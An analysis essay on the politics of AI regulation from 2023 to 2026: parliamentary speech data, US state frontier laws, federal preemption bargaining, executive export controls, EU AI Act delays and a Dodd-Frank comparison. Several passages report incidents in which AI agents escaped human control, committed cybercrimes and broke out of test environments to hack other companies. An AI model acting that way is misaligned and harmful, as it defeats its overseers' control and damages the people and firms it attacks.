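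Even when legislators discuss how AI affects workers, they seldom propose restraining it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model picked out 5,317 that connected it with work. The model then recorded up to two responses that each speaker proposed. Its classifications of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

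The table gives each response's share of all the responses in those 5,317 speeches. The topics come from a looser, exploratory analysis.

| Response | Share | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Economic growth and national investment (39%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and protection of creative work and media (36%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%) |
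| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support and safety nets (64%) |

Earlier research on automation implied that politicians would mainly debate how to compensate the losers. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to matter less than enablement or regulation, and found that it did. They suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large enough group of identifiable losers to organise politics around.

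The 21.8% does not measure support for safety rules. A speech about AI-designed weapons would count only if the speaker linked it to work. The main topics under regulation were copyright, job safeguards, regulation compatible with innovation, and oversight of algorithms that manage staff. Dangerous models were not a main topic. Copyright alone accounts for about 8% of all responses, more than three times the share for compensation.

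Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. Among speeches that took a clear view, about 90% of those from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because several studies have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

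Parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology. This is a reason not to predict what a party will do in power from its speeches in opposition, though the comparison can't show that taking office makes a party more favourable to AI.

Speeches on AI and work rose from only about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. More speeches may not lead to laws, and the data end before the AI incidents of summer 2026 and the US midterms.

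### Three states pass similar laws

The American laws that address dangerous models came mostly from experts and a few committed legislators. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a working group of researchers wrote a report on how California should approach the most capable models, and the state's next bill followed, according to Kiowa County Press. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that legislators in several states responded to the SB 1047 dispute by focusing more on transparency and less on liability.

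The result in California was SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes its signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle and says the law immediately became a target in Washington. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, and by October 2026 three states had enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

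Anger about the distribution of gains explains little of this. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Georgia's voters had shown that power bills could decide an election and almost a year before the spending against Alex Bores peaked. Party control fits better, since Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. It can't be the whole explanation, because many other Democratic-controlled states have passed no such law.

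The argument about economic dependence also has trouble explaining California, which acted first even though no state has more to lose from a fall in AI profits. Dependence may instead have influenced how much the law demanded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. That requirement is also one of the least expensive for developers to meet.

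### Bargaining over preemption

Companies that face several state laws have a strong reason to want a single federal law to replace them. Their opponents mainly want to know whether that law would be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't.

The 2025 moratorium would have broadly stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and it offered them almost nothing in return. Negotiators had cut the term to five years before the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise partly because she feared it would weaken protection for children and musicians. The coalition against the moratorium was very large because its members only needed to agree on stopping it.

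Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, seeking to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in". On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the order also asked for a draft federal law to override state laws that conflict with his policy. An order can't repeal a state law by itself. Senator Ed Markey still proposed denying the administration money to carry out Trump's order, Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reports.

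On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first serious offer of an exchange, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have moved much of the three state laws into federal law and added outside audits, while barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange, which Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses as "reverse federalism".

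Future of Privacy Forum's comparison makes it possible to see what safety advocates would have gained and lost.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits of large developers | No | No | Yes | Every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $3m for repeat violations | $3m for repeat violations | $1m per violation per day |

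The audits would have been a large gain in most of the country, but the reporting deadline would have been looser than in New York or Illinois. States would also have been unable to respond to new dangers until the three years were up.

Safety groups mostly rejected the exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

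The draft had other opponents too. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three Democrats had helped release it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but listed opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

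Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new version overrode fewer state laws and had stronger auditing provisions. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press statements. In another statement in the collection, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

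ARI still had reservations. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but pointed out that preemption would begin immediately, while the private auditing market would take years to set up. Preemption would also be permanent, since the bill no longer had the draft's three-year limit. The government could halt a model's deployment, but the developer would be the first to decide whether a risky release was acceptable. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

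The revision also suggests how lawmakers can set aside complaints about jobs while pursuing rules on dangerous models. Worries about work shaped part of the June draft, which would have made employers give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The draft's sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill about safety and national security. It developed only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, so it presumably left out the layoff notices.

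### Action without a new statute

The federal government's most forceful intervention in 2026 did not require a vote in Congress. At the start of June, Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Officials would have up to 30 days to examine the models for cybersecurity and national-security risks. The order included an explicit statement that it created no licensing requirement.

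On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing system.

Unequal gains seem unlikely to have caused these restrictions. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and the June order was about security. A president who opposed new regulation still restricted a leading American company, which suggests that security concerns can lead a government to restrict AI despite economic dependence on it, something public resentment has not done.

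The action was fast, but it did little to bind a later government. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. A law would specify which dangers justify blocking a model, give the developer a way to appeal and require the next administration to apply the same test. Executive power can also weaken the case for passing a law. In September, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Trahan drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI in public rather than leaving it to the security agencies to do so privately.

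### The warnings of September 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged that month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to create a special committee on AI. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* cites as reasons Coxon's resignation and an estimate by the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade.

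On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory government standards, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). They cited whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control and committed cybercrimes. The signatories included Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed income, but the letter did not mention inequality or AI profits. On the same day, members of both parties urged House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

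Thune, Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill. Stan, summarising a Reuters report, writes that the bill would give developers a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators had not published a text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

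These terms were much stricter than anything in SB 53, so the incidents and warnings may have changed what Republican leaders would consider, but they did not produce a law. Trump called the alarm a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote in the time available.

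Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" that companies would control. This route is quicker, but any one senator can block it. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said that passing an AI bill before the midterms would be "impossible". Several other bipartisan bills were waiting, but the sponsors had not agreed on one text, and the president opposed all new restrictions.

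Resentment of AI companies may still have made it politically safer for senators to support a strict bill. The sponsors' stated reasons don't rule this out, because politicians don't state all their motives publicly. But the stricter proposals came soon after the incidents, while complaints about jobs and power bills had been building for more than a year without leading to similar proposals in Congress.

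### A Democratic Congress and a Republican veto

Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the midterm campaign, but that the result may be a turning point for the industry. Democrats will control both chambers and choose the committee chairs from January 2027, so control of the agenda will change whether or not voters were thinking about AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

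On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could set stricter rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings, and neither of them mentioned who profits from AI.

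In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any such bill would have to survive a presidential veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Londono sees this as a chance for light regulation that Trump could accept. Congress could also attach safety rules to a bill the president needs, such as the defence bill that supporters of preemption tried to use in 2025.

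A veto could leave the states as the main source of binding rules until at least January 2029. The companies would then face more state laws, and might accept a stricter federal law in exchange for preemption. If the president opposed both strict rules and state rules, a Democratic majority in Congress would have little reason to pass the bill the president wanted.

### Why Europe postponed part of its AI Act

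The European Union passed its law before most of this happened, then delayed parts of the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 start date for duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

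The Commission's practical reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to comply with duties whose details were unfinished. The industry had also lobbied hard, and the Trump administration had criticised EU technology rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

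The example of those European companies shows that a government can weaken its rules because its economy gets too little of the gains from AI, as well as because it depends on a large share of them. Europe has few of AI's big winners, and its politicians worried that strict rules would keep it that way. This complicates the view that concentrated gains protect the industry from regulation.

The delay did not cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which are the closest European equivalent to the American safety laws. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They apply to a few very large developers, most of them American, so postponing them would have helped far fewer European businesses. That may be one reason they were not postponed. Another may be that they were already in force when the Commission proposed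 the delay.

### What happened to Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 shows that much of a law can remain unfinished after the anger behind it fades. Congress passed it after a financial crisis in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes, and left much of the detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the act required. Five years after the act passed, regulators had finished fewer than two-thirds of them.

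One of the rules, the Volcker rule, was meant to stop banks from speculating for their own profit. Kimberly Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined whom federal agencies met while preparing it. Financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for roughly 78% of the meetings, and public-interest, labour, research and similar groups for about 12%. Thousands of ordinary people wrote to the agencies, but most sent form letters with little that officials could use in a technical rule. The meeting counts show who was still paying attention, but they don't measure influence.

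In 2018 Congress weakened part of the act. It raised the threshold for stricter federal supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve keep some stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, but 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus also voted for the change.

The law's beneficiaries help explain their votes. It helped regional banks and small local lenders, which operate in almost every state and are far more popular than Wall Street. The largest banks remained above the threshold. The biggest firms had been an easy target in 2010 because gains were concentrated among them. Loosening the rules in 2018 was easier because more firms benefited.

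Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher asset threshold for stricter rules, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors. It also found that looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective, though nobody can show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

Most of Dodd-Frank remained law, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau it created survived, but that doesn't guarantee enforcement. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, and Congress cut the cap on its funding from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

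An AI law could weaken in the same ways. The June draft would have applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a later Congress could raise that figure to help medium-sized companies. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department decide which changes to a model were "substantial" enough to require a new report. A narrow definition would excuse many updates without anyone repealing the law. Supporters could protect the law by putting more detail in the statute, but detailed rules go out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months.

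### Should safety advocates ally with economic populists?

Economic populists want to take wealth or power from technology companies on behalf of ordinary people. Some of them already work with safety advocates. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. Safety advocates disagree about whether such alliances will help them pass a law.

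The first argument for the coalition is that it can win votes. Few people will choose a candidate because of a rule on testing models, but many care about jobs, children and power bills, and unions and consumer groups know how to organise those voters. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to pass technology regulation, and a Democrat who ignored those groups would struggle to win. The coalition also helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. If public concern keeps growing, advocates who refuse a weak bill now may get a stronger one later.

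In *The Flood*, Leicht presents that case fairly but argues against committing the whole movement to it. Most members of the coalition would never accept preemption in return for rules on catastrophic risk, so safety advocates who depend on them can't either. Leicht liked the June draft and objects that ARI's advertisements against Trahan attacked preemption and ignored the bill's safety provisions. A legislator who cares about dangerous models but disagrees with unions or privacy groups may conclude that helping safety advocates is not worth the trouble.

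Leicht would prefer many safety groups, each able to speak to different politicians. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a conservative worried about China won't respond to the arguments that persuade a trade unionist. More groups could also absorb the donations Leicht expects from AI company employees who have grown rich from stock-market listings. Concentrated gains would then fund regulation's supporters as well as its opponents. That money could strain an alliance with populists, who might not want help from people with AI fortunes.

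Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties in the parliaments they examined mostly welcomed AI, so a coalition of the populist left and right may be hard to form outside the United States. Such a coalition has a better chance in Washington, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley have already broken with their party's leaders on AI.

The revision of the June draft gives each side some support. The next version came seven weeks later and overrode fewer state laws, so the draft's critics were right that a better offer was possible. But Public Knowledge and Purser supported the revision, and Purser credited it to "substantial engagement and feedback", which resembles what Leicht recommends more than an advertising campaign does. Pressure and engagement happened at the same time, so the outcome can't show which of them led the sponsors to revise the draft.

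Much of the disagreement comes down to what advocates lose by waiting. Suppose the existing state laws are worth 1 unit of safety, a federal compromise on offer today is worth 1.5, and a stronger law passed later would be worth 3. If the stronger law has a chance p of passing, and the state laws remain when it fails, then:

Value of waiting = 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Advocates should refuse the compromise if p is above 25%. But if dangerous models arrive during the delay, the later law will prevent less harm. If that reduces its value from 3 to 2, waiting is worth only 1 + p, and advocates should refuse only if p is above 50%. They therefore have good reason to take a modest deal if they expect rapid AI progress and a presidential veto until 2029, but to hold out and stay allied with the populists if they expect the new Congress to attach a strong law to a bill that Trump must sign.
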